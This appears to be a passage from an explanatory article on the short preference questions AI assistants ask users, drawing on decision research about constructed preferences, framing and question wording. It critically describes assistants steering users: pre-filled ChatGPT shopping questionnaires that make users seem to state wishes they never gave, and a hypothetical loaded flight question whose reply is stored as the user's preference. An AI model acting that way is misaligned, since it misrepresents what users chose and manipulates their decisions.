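# Micro-queries: asking users short questions about their preferences without leading them

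## What is a micro-query?

A micro-query is a short question about a preference that a computer system asks its user during a task. The user can answer it in seconds, for example by tapping an option. A writing assistant might ask whether a summary should be brief or detailed, and a shopping assistant might ask roughly how much the buyer wants to spend. Micro-queries are useful because requests usually leave something unspecified, and the system would otherwise have to guess it.

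"Micro-query" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Researchers study these questions under broader headings, including preference elicitation and clarifying questions. Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them or having them choose, and it covers long interviews as well as single taps. A clarifying question is one an assistant asks before answering because the request leaves something open. It counts as a micro-query when it is short and concerns a preference. "Which airport are you leaving from?" is short but isn't a micro-query, because it asks for a fact that the traveller knows or can look up.

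A preference also differs from a requirement. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), an experiment on how people treat an assistant's answer after it has asked them questions, makes this distinction. In one of its scenarios, a person is buying a smart lock that must be installed within a week. The deadline is a requirement, so a plan that misses it is wrong. Whether the buyer would rather install the lock alone or have someone else do it is a preference, because either plan can meet the deadline and only the buyer can decide between them.

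Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea in *PrefDisco*, a test of how well language models discover what a user wants. For a given task only a few attributes matter, such as how much jargon an explanation contains. The user's profile gives each attribute θ a preferred value *v* (little jargon, say) and a weight *w* for its importance relative to the others, with the weights adding up to 1. The system cannot see the profile. At each turn it chooses either ask(θ), a question about one attribute, or answer, which ends the questioning. A micro-query is a single ask(θ). The difference between value and weight matters for short questions because "Do you like plain language?" elicits a value, but many decisions depend on the weight.

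### The parts of a micro-query

A micro-query has six parts: a trigger, a wording, a set of options, a default, a way to decline, and a use for the answer. One example is AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets the AI model Claude stop and show its user a small menu. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* documents the tool for developers who build applications on Claude.

The trigger is whatever makes the system stop and ask. Claude calls the tool when a task has several valid approaches and it needs direction, for example on which database a new project should use. Anthropic distinguishes this from requests for permission, where Claude has already chosen an action, such as deleting files, and needs a yes or no. Models differ a lot in how readily they ask. The 21 models that Li and colleagues tested asked 1.42 questions on average, although they had five turns. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay,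 Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) found that models such as GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions in a simulated shopping task.

In Anthropic's format, the wording consists of a question and a header of at most 12 characters. Claude writes both on the spot, along with the options. The application's developer displays them and passes the selection back, but cannot add questions to this flow. So ordinarily nobody has reviewed the question before the user reads it, whereas survey writers can draft and test a question before anyone has to answer it.

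Each question has two to four options, each with a label and a description. Anthropic's example is "How should I format the output?", with the choices "Summary" (a brief overview of key points) and "Detailed" (a full explanation with examples). Where a visual comparison would help, as with page layouts, a developer can have Claude attach a small mock-up to each option. Zheng and colleagues gave every question exactly two options and described one benefit and one downside of each to make the trade-off clear.

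A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. Anthropic's format has no field for one. Claude pauses its work until the user replies, however long that takes, so a missing reply is not treated as a choice, though it does hold up the task.

Anthropic advises developers to let users decline the prepared options by adding an "Other" choice that accepts typed text, since those options won't always cover what people want. A newer version of its guide also covers applications that let the user dismiss the question and type a general reply instead of answering. Developers decide whether to offer either feature, and in an application with neither, users can only pick from the two to four choices Claude wrote.

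Finally, the application sends Claude a record that pairs the text of the question with the label of the chosen option, such as "How should I format the output?" with "Summary". Claude uses this answer to continue the task. The record has no field for how strongly the user felt or whether they had thought about the matter before.

### Where people meet them today

Zheng and colleagues observe that assistants built on large language models increasingly ask clarifying questions, citing product pages from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those pages and a few others support this observation.

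Coding agents, programs that write and change software with little supervision, ask users questions through option menus. A developer's comparison, *Structured Input Showdown*, found such menus in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Rao's *Feat: request user input tool*, the code change that introduced the Codex menu, allowed one to three questions at a time, with the instruction "Prefer 1 unless multiple independent decisions block progress." A later change by Cunningham, *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX*, added "Other/None" answers, room for notes, and a confirmation step for users about to submit with questions unanswered.

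Research assistants ask questions before they start because the work is long and a wrong guess can waste all of it. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions to confirm a user's goals before it begins searching and writing a report. Users can also edit the research plan ChatGPT proposes, which gives them a second chance to correct a misunderstanding.

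Shopping assistants probably ask the most micro-queries. When OpenAI launched a shopping mode in November 2025, it wrote in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* that the assistant would ask about the buyer's budget, who the item was for and which features mattered. Buyers could also mark suggested products "Not interested" or "More like this", which is a micro-query with almost no words.

*The Form Before the Answer* (Ptacek, 2026) reports how common this has become. Over two days in October 2026, Rankscale, which Ptacek runs, collected 7,313 ChatGPT answers to 765 buying prompts in Germany, the UK and the US, and 79.4% of the answers came with a short questionnaire. The questionnaires averaged 4.4 questions and nearly always included one about budget. Rankscale sells brands a way to track how they appear in AI answers, so the study is also marketing, but its data are still useful.

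ChatGPT had already ticked an option in 99.4% of the choice questions, and 86.5% of the questionnaires arrived completely filled in. For running shoes in the US, it had ticked a budget of $100 to $150 in 24 of 27 forms. For video games, it had assumed a PlayStation 5 in 80 of 85. A buyer who presses the button underneath without changing anything appears to have answered four or five questions about their own wishes. In Anthropic's arrangement, by contrast, a question stays open if the user doesn't answer it.

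Saracay and colleagues raise the more basic objection that most shopping assistants assume buyers could state every preference if pressed. They argue that many buyers instead have what decision researchers call constructed preferences, which they form when they are asked or when they choose.

The remaining kind of question has little to do with the user's task. Google occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its workspace for trying out models, two responses to the same prompt side by side and asks which one they prefer. Google says it does this to learn which outputs users find most helpful. ChatGPT asks a similar question, which one user quoted in a complaint on OpenAI's forum titled *Stupid Feature*: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The user had received two responses that were practically identical apart from a capital letter. On other occasions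 both responses were wrong, and the user still felt forced to pick one. This is one person's complaint, but it points to a real gap in the design, because the prompt, as the user describes it, had no option for "neither" or "no difference".

### Three uses of an answer

A system can use the answer to a micro-query to finish the current task, update a stored profile of the user, or train a model.

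When people tap an answer to a micro-query, they expect it to be used to finish their task. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide for developers describes how ChatGPT's deep research uses these answers. One model asks about the user's preferences, goals or constraints. A model then combines the replies with the original request into a longer, more detailed prompt for the research model. A casual reply can therefore reach the research model as a firm instruction.

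A system that stores the answer in a user's profile can use it in later tasks. In *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may use its memory of a user to choose which products to show. For example, if a user who has said they dislike clowns searches for goofy dog costumes, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes. OpenAI adds that the user might have been open to one. In that case, the system has wrongly applied a remark about clowns to dogs dressed as clowns. The user can ask for an adjustment, but only if they notice that something is missing.

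Training has the widest effect because it can change how a model treats everyone. OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out. It handles explicit feedback separately, so someone who has opted out can still choose to rate a response with a thumbs up or down. Deep research conversations follow the same data settings as ordinary chats. If a user has memory switched on and has not opted out of training, a single tap on an option could therefore serve all three purposes, although the question usually refers only to the current task.

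The best-known way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI described the procedure when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Its staff took a message the model had written, sampled several alternative versions, and had human trainers rank them from best to worst. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs by how much it predicts people would prefer them. They then adjusted the chat model so that its outputs scored higher, and repeated the process several times. Because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the trainers' choices, if the way trainers were asked biased those choices, the bias can pass into the scores and from there into the chat model's behaviour.

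The format of a comparison can itself bias the answers. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) had raters compare two chatbot responses on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). The scale has no midpoint, so raters who thought the responses were tied had to pick 4 or 5, which the instructions define as a slight preference for one side. The data would then show a weak preference where the rater had none. This may do little harm if such raters split evenly between 4 and 5, but it biases the results if they lean towards whichever response they read first.

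### Two flights

OpenAI announced in its November 2026 release notes that its ChatGPT agents can help a user book a hotel and pay for it once the user has approved the purchase. Suppose a similar assistant has to book a trip and has narrowed its search to two flights. Flight A costs $900 and takes 21 hours. Flight B costs $1,140 and takes 14 hours. The assistant can't tell which flight the traveller would want, so it asks, "Would you like to avoid the exhausting layover?"

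The trigger is sound because both flights are valid bookings and the choice depends on the traveller. In Li and colleagues' terms, the values are hardly in doubt, since nearly everyone would rather pay less and arrive sooner, but the assistant doesn't know how much weight this traveller gives to each. Flight B costs $240 more and saves seven hours, so it is the better choice only for someone who would pay more than about $34 for each hour saved.

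The question doesn't collect that information because it leaves out the price and describes the layover with a word that makes it sound unpleasant. The only options are yes and no, so a traveller whose answer depends on the price can't say so, and answering "yes" commits them to paying $240. If the assistant also keeps a profile, it may record that the traveller avoids layovers and apply that to a trip where the direct flight costs $900 more.

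The traveller may never have weighed $240 against seven hours before being asked. By wording the question this way, the assistant makes that comparison for the traveller and then treats the reply as the traveller's own preference.

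## Do people have a preference before they are asked?

When the assistant asks about the layover, the traveller may be reporting a preference they already had or one they have just worked out. The difference matters to a system that stores the reply or trains on it, because a newly worked-out preference might have been different if the question had been asked differently. Decision researchers hold roughly three positions on which usually happens.

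### Three positions

On the retrieval view, people already have preferences and a good question reveals them. Standard economic theory likewise assumes that people can rank any two options and choose the one they rank higher. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) wrote in *Knowing What You Want* that, for researchers who study values and attitudes, it is "an article of faith" that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. On this view, bias in an answer comes from the question, and a better question would remove it.

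On the construction view, people often build a preference while answering. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argued that consumers often have no well-defined preference stored, because they can process only so much information, and that they put one together using whatever strategy suits the task. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than two decades of experiments. He thinks the evidence favours the view that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People may still have existing preferences about simple, familiar things, such as taking their coffee black.

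The basic-values view lies between these two. Baruch Fischhoff, who asked "Is there anything in there?" in the title of a 1991 paper on eliciting values, thinks there is something, but less than most questions require. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, 2006), he writes that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they must construct specific preferences from more basic values. According to his handbook chapter *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006), someone has to specify the question, and the respondent then has to understand its terms, derive a value for that case from more general ones, and express it in the required form. Our traveller might firmly believe that money is tight this year and that arriving exhausted ruins a trip, but would still have to work out whether seven hours are worth $240.

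Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe more fully what those general values might be. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values such as security, and cite research showing that the abstract values last a long time. They also criticize most work on aligning AI with human preferences for treating those preferences as fixed.

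These views lead to different predictions about asking a person the same thing in two ways. If the preference is already there, both questions should produce the same ranking, a property decision theorists call procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compare it to weighing two objects. The same object should come out heavier whether one puts them on opposite sides of a balance or weighs each separately on a scale.

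### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a high probability of winning a modest amount, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of winning much more. One pair was:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
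- **$ bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is the average amount it would pay over many plays. Here the two are almost identical:

- P bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- $ bet: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the P bet should ask more for it than for the $ bet. But when students had chosen the P bet, they later put a higher price on the $ bet 83% of the time, which is called a preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the P bet.

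Two more experiments varied the conditions. The table shows how often people reversed in each direction, calculated from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Experiment | People | Price question | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher (share of P choices) | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher (share of $ choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
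| II | 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | Lowest selling price, bets played for money | 56% | 11% |

The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average was 3.10 when they chose the P bet and then reversed, and 3.06 when they chose it and stayed consistent. These ratings suggest that the students didn't reverse because they were indifferent about which bet they got. This is a problem for any system that plans to ask users how sure they are, because the students felt just as strongly about preferences they reversed an hour later when asked a different question.

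Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Suppose that a person truly prefers the P bet with probability *p*, whichever way the question comes, and that all reversals are slips made at random while choosing or pricing. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the P bet came out ahead both times, *d* the share in which the $ bet did, and *b* and *c* the shares for the two kinds of reversal. It then follows that

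*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

For any probability *p*, *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25. The three experiments gave values between about 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of *p* fits. The slips-only account comes closest at *p* = 0.5, but then both kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, one kind made up 42.5% of all pairs and the other 3.1%.

The third experiment was designed to get the most careful answers possible. Each student worked alone with the experimenter, went through the choices and prices three times, heard their own earlier answers before giving a final one, and then played the bets. Six of the 14 students still reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, and five more did so sometimes.

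An interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed shows how someone with such a pattern could lose points. The student had chosen the P bet three times out of three, but his final prices were 550 points for the $ bet and 400 for the P bet. An experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet he preferred, and then buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and would hold neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Economists call this a money pump. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt. Another student explained that the value of the $ bet had "changed because it wasn't being compared with something."

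*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* describes how Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where patrons reversed their preferences as students had, even for bets that lose money on average. In a typical pair, both bets had an expected value of nine chips, worth $2.25. Of the gamblers who chose the P bet, 87% set a higher selling price on the $ bet.

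### How the response format changes the weights

Tversky and colleagues explain such reversals by contingent weighting: the weight a person gives to each attribute depends on how they have to respond. In a simplified form, the value of an option with attributes *x* and *y* is

*V*<sub>R</sub> = *a*<sub>R</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>R</sub>*y*

where R is the response format, such as choosing or naming a price. On the retrieval view, the weights *a* and *b* belong to the person and the R is unnecessary. With contingent weighting they can change with R, and if they change enough, so does the ranking.

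People's preferences seem to change for two main reasons. One is that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose, which Tversky and colleagues call the prominence effect. In an experiment that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67% picked it. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Tversky and colleagues suggest that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, whereas filling in a number forces people to work out how much of one thing they would give up for another.

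The other reason is compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as the answer. People pricing a bet answer in dollars, so they tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust down for the risk, usually by too little. In the first of the 1971 experiments, selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while those for the P bets were a few cents below. If matching units are the cause, bets with prizes other than money should produce fewer reversals. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tried this with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, and the rate fell from 41% to 24%. Since some reversals remained, compatibility is probably only part of the explanation.

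Preferences can also reverse when no gambling is involved. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment. But when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% named a larger sum for the later one. This choice is similar to the traveller's problem, which also trades money against time.

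The traveller could reverse if they value time more when choosing a flight than when naming a price. Flight B is worth its higher fare to anyone who values an hour at more than about $34. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the traveller considers time the more important attribute and values an hour at $45 when choosing between the flights, but at $25 when asked "How much extra would you pay to arrive seven hours sooner?" They would choose Flight B for an extra $240, yet say they would pay at most $175 extra. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found this kind of gap with pairs of options that differed on attributes such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when giving a monetary value, and rating scales fell in between.

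This is a problem for the user profile that Li and colleagues use in their test, which gives each attribute one weight. A researcher can write such a profile for a simulated user, but a real traveller may have one weight for choosing and another for pricing, and it isn't obvious which an assistant should store. Most reversals come from people overpricing the $ bet relative to their choices, but Slovic warns that this doesn't make the choice the "true" preference.

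### When the same question gets a different answer

In a preference reversal, the question format changes, but people's answers can also change when the question stays the same. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same questions. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report, and called their answers non-attitudes.

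Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the training of language models in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. People without an opinion still answer, they explain, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the results dramatically. Well-informed people do this too, since they may also lack a stable opinion on something they have never considered. A user who just wants the assistant to carry on may likewise choose without having a preference when a menu has two options and no way to say "I don't mind".

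But an unstable answer doesn't prove that the person has no views. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered another explanation, which Zaller developed further in 1992. People hold many considerations on a topic, some pulling one way and some the other. When asked a question, they answer from whichever ones come to mind, so the same person can give a different answer another time.

In a simplified example, suppose the traveller has five relevant considerations. Three favour the cheap Flight A, and two, including a dislike of layovers, favour the fast Flight B. Each time someone asks, three of the five come to mind at random, and the traveller picks the flight that most of them favour. That is Flight A in seven of the ten possible samples, so the traveller would pick Flight A 70% of the time and Flight B 30% of the time, without having changed their mind about anything.

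Now suppose the question mentions an "exhausting layover", so that the dislike of layovers always comes to mind. The other two considerations come from the remaining four, and Flight A wins only if both of them favour it, which happens in three of six cases. Its share falls from 70% to 50%. The question has added no information and the traveller's considerations are the same as before. (Framing, anchoring and the order of options can all affect answers by changing what people think about, which is a subject for the next section.)

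Converse's weak correlations are consistent with both explanations. Asking the traveller repeatedly would produce only noise if they have no opinion, but if they are sampling, it would reveal a real leaning towards Flight A that an assistant could reasonably act on. A micro-query is asked only once, and we can't tell from a single answer of "Flight B" which explanation is correct.

### The case for preferences that come first

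Some economists tried hard to explain away preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 ways in which the original results might be irrelevant to economics, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists. In 1979 they published experiments that controlled for these possibilities and still found reversals.

Plott later proposed the discovered-preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they act on them consistently. If so, their first answers to an unfamiliar question are tentative, and experiments that collect only those answers don't reliably measure their preferences.

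The best evidence for Plott's view comes from experiments by Chu and Chu and by Cox and Grether, which Slovic cites. In market settings, repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eventually eliminated the reversals. This rules out the idea that reversals are unavoidable, but the support for Plott is fairly narrow. Reversals persisted when Knez and Smith let people trade their bets in a market, and when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien turned inconsistent participants into money pumps.

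It's also unclear what people learned when the reversals did stop. They may have discovered which bet they had preferred all along. Or they may have learned that mismatched answers cost them money, and changed either their choice or their price to make the two match. If people who trained in different ways ended up with the same ranking, that would be better evidence that they had discovered an existing preference.

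The hypothesis is less reassuring for micro-queries than it first seems. If Plott is right, stable preferences appear after people have chosen many times and experienced the consequences, but a micro-query records only the first choice. Regular shoppers might already have had this practice from buying and eating the same groceries every week, but someone buying their first smart lock has not.

Itamar Simonson (2008) also defended prior preferences, arguing that researchers had concentrated on how context sways choices and had neglected inherent preferences, which people have independently of the context and may not notice until they encounter the right product. The example in his paper's title is a "medium" pillow. How firm a pillow someone sleeps well on depends a good deal on their neck, and the wording of a question won't change that.

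This seems right, and preference reversals don't refute it. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched their bets on expected value, so a modest shift in weights could flip the order. It couldn't if the gap between the options were large enough. Near-ties don't explain every reversal, since Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel made the expected values unequal and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. But people's choices were mostly consistent with one another. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people who had reversed to choose between the two bets, and between each bet and a sum of money. Only 10% of the reversal patterns involved choices that contradicted one another. The inconsistency arose mainly when people had to name a price.

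Inherent preferences are hard to measure. Someone may have a definite preference for firm pillows before a shop asks, and still tap "medium" because it sounds safe. The shop would learn much more by letting them sleep a night on each pillow than by wording the question better.

The evidence fits the basic-values view best. Pure retrieval can't explain why careful people with money at stake rank two bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. Pure construction does not easily explain why people are consistent within one format, or why they have dispositions such as the sleeper's. People usually seem to know which direction they want to go in, such as cheaper, sooner or safer. But they often lack a settled rate for trading one against another, and many micro-queries ask for that rate.

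### When a preference probably exists already

A preference is most likely to exist before the question when the choice is familiar, the person has experienced the results, and few attributes conflict. If the choice is familiar, the person has already had to make up their mind. Experience gives them the feedback that Plott's account depends on and lets them discover dispositions they couldn't have guessed. When few attributes conflict, there is little to trade off, so the response format is less able to change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that when people compare model outputs for training, their judgments probably rest on stable preferences if one response is clearly better, and that ambiguous or value-laden comparisons are more of a concern.

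A choice can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. Someone who has bought several houses has plenty of experience, but still has to weigh price against location, size and commuting time with each purchase. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream involves hardly any conflict, but someone who has tried neither can only guess which they would prefer.

In the flight example, whether a preference already exists depends on the traveller. A consultant who flies the route every month, pays for the tickets, and has tried both the long layover and the quicker connection probably knows whether the quicker one is worth $240. If asked a question that states both fares and both durations, the consultant would mostly recall that knowledge. If the same consultant books for a family of four, the extra cost becomes $960 and the children would have to sit through the long layover too. This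 trade-off is new to the consultant, so a stored note that this user "prefers shorter flights" could be wrong.

Someone making their first long-haul trip, to a sister's wedding, meets only some of the conditions. They know that they'd like to spend less and arrive sooner. They may also know that they have $1,000 for the flight, or that they must be awake for a dinner on the evening they land. But they have never spent 21 hours travelling, so they can't know how bad it would be, and they haven't worked out how much they would pay to save an hour. If the assistant asks them to choose between the flights, they will answer, and may feel quite sure, but they will have formed the answer in a few seconds from whatever the screen showed them. The assistant could first ask about the budget and the dinner, which they knew about beforehand.

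## How does the form of a short question change the answer?

People who form a preference on the spot draw on the information at hand, much of which is on the screen. Changing a question's wording, options or setting can therefore change the answer, even if the flights, fares and durations stay the same. A systematic shift of this kind is called question-induced bias. Kanwal and Tran draw the strong conclusion from research on this bias that asking people for a preference is itself an intervention in how they form one.

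The bias can arise in at least seven ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. When other researchers repeated famous experiments with thousands of people, some produced similar results, but one of the most famous mostly did not.

### Loaded words

"Would you like to avoid the exhausting layover?" presupposes that the layover will be exhausting. The traveller can say yes or no, but neither answer disputes the description. Loftus and Palmer (1974), who studied the courtroom version of this problem, defined a leading question as one whose form or content suggests the answer the questioner wants.

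Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* lists average estimates from 40.8 mph for "smashed" to 31.8 mph for "contacted". In a second experiment, students who had read "smashed" were more likely to say a week later that they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. This result is less clear than the textbook version suggests, because Zwaan reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus now recalls the students may have heard glass breaking.

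Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the effect on speed. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people and found no overall difference between "smashed" and "hit", or between "smashed" and "contacted". When asked what the verbs imply in general, participants put "smashed" at about 59 mph and "contacted" at about 18 mph, so they understood the difference but didn't let it override what they had seen.

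In exploratory analyses, the verb made more difference to people who wrote short descriptions of the crash, and to people who saw little difference in severity between the two verbs. So loaded wording may influence people most when they have only a rough idea of the thing described and the wording doesn't seem loaded to them.

A first-time long-haul traveller knows little about what 21 hours in transit is like and, unlike the viewers in the crash experiment, has no film to check the word "exhausting" against. The failed replications are therefore only partly reassuring, though they do mean that we can't use the crash experiment as proof that "exhausting" will sway the traveller. In a closer example, Pew Research Center asked a random half of respondents in January 2019 about the availability of "jobs" in their area and the other half about "good jobs". More people said there were plenty of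 "jobs", but the adjective also changed what the question was about.

The choice of verb can matter even when two questions seem to be opposites. In 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, describe a meta-analysis of the many later attempts to repeat this. The average effect is large, but it varies so much between questions that some studies find the opposite.

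Researchers disagree about what changes when a question uses "forbid" instead of "allow". According to *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, people hold similar attitudes whichever verb is used but translate them differently into "yes" and "no", perhaps because forbidding something sounds drastic. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments with 655 people in which the verb also affected how people responded to arguments. People considering whether to forbid something, such as barbecues in public parks, relied less on their initial opinion and changed their minds more than those considering whether to allow it.

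The wording of a yes-or-no question can change which flights an assistant shows a traveller. The assistant might ask "Should I rule out long layovers?" or "Should I include long layovers?" If the traveller is inclined to say no to both, flights with long layovers stay in the results after the first question and disappear after the second.

### Gains and losses

Framing means describing the same facts in different ways, for example as a gain or as a loss. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read the same options described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people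 would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the other group.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated this in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, as part of the Many Labs project, which tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. They measured each effect with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (how widely people's answers vary). The framing effect had a *d* of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. For this problem, that works out at a gap of a little under 30 percentage points instead of 50, which is still large.

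Participants in all 36 samples read the same story, however. Monin and Oppenheimer point out in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* that repeating one scenario in many laboratories shows that the effect generalizes across people, but not that it generalizes to other scenarios. The flight problem is quite different, since nobody is gambling and the stakes are $240 and seven hours.

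A basketball experiment that Holmes and colleagues cite is more similar. People thought more highly of a player who "makes 60%" of his free throws than of one who "misses 40%", unless they knew a lot about professional basketball. One explanation is that people treat the choice of words as a hint. If someone mentions the misses, the player is probably worse than average. If so, responding to a frame isn't necessarily irrational, because in ordinary conversation the hint is often correct. But the hint misleads people if a language model picked the frame for no particular reason.

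With the flights, the frame depends on which one the assistant treats as the starting point. "Would you pay $240 more to arrive seven hours sooner?" starts from Flight A, so the traveller would lose money and gain time by switching. "Would you travel seven hours longer to save $240?" starts from Flight B, so they would lose time and gain money. Suppose, for illustration, that a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, and that the traveller values an hour at *h* dollars. They will then switch

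- from A to B if 7*h* > 2 × $240, which means that *h* is above about $69
- from B to A if $240 > 2 × 7*h*, which means that *h* is below about $17.

Anyone who values an hour at between $17 and $69 will stay with whichever flight the question started from. If losses carried no extra weight, the dividing line would be $34 for either starting flight. So the frame would not affect travellers with extreme preferences, but it would determine the answer for everyone in the middle, who are the people the assistant most needs to ask.

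### The tendency to agree

Some people tend to say "yes" or "agree" whatever the statement is, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing is polite, and it takes less effort than looking for reasons to disagree. Researchers can test for acquiescence by asking one group a question and another group its exact opposite. If people don't favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, the two shares of "yes" should add up to 100%.

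Kamoen and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Falthzik and Jolson that compared positive statements, such as "Unit pricing is beneficial to a majority of consumers", with negative versions, such as the same sentence with "not beneficial". For seven of the 12 statements, people were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative one.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) used a question very close to a micro-query. At the end of a questionnaire, they asked 1,920 online workers whether they wanted to hear about future surveys. Some saw "Notify me about more health surveys" and others saw "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", each with "Yes" and "No" as options. With the first wording, 91.7% said yes and so chose to be notified. With the second, only about 29% chose to be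 notified, because about 71% again said yes.

The second topic casts doubt on strong acquiescence as an explanation. When half of the participants were also offered information about organ donation, 24.9% said yes to "Send me more information" and about 35% said yes to "Do NOT send me more information". These shares add up to only about 60%, so people leaned towards "no".

A simpler explanation may be that most people overlooked the word "NOT". Let *p* be the share who say yes to the positive version, and suppose that a share *m* of those who see the negative version miss the "NOT" and answer as if it weren't there. The share who say yes to the negative version should then be

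*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)

Chandrashekar and colleagues' figures give a misreading rate, *m*, of about 75% for the first topic and 79% for the second, so almost the same rate accounts for both results even though they point in opposite directions. This calculation was made after the fact and doesn't prove that people misread the question, but misreading fits the results better than a general tendency to agree.

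Rugg's results also lean towards "no". 25% would allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them, a total of 79% rather than the 100% expected if the wording made no difference. Kamoen and colleagues found something similar in 12 experiments in which Dutch readers rated texts. For five of 13 pairs of opposites, people were more willing to reject the negative description than to accept the positive one. For example, they rated a text about 0.6 points more personal, on a scale of roughly seven, when asked how impersonal it was. The other eight pairs showed no consistent effect.

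An assistant therefore can't correct for people's tendency to agree by discounting every "yes" by the same amount. When one tap decides between two flights $240 apart in price, "Shall I book the faster flight?" would probably favour Flight B, because saying yes is easy and lets the task continue. The effect of "Would you like to avoid the exhausting layover?" is harder to predict, because "yes" rejects something and a hurried traveller could get it backwards.

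### What is on the list

When a question comes with options, people usually choose from those options even if they would have said something else unprompted. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this in 1979 by asking Americans what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a card with five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other group answered in their own words. *Wiki surveys* reports that nearly 60% of this second group's answers fell outside the five categories.

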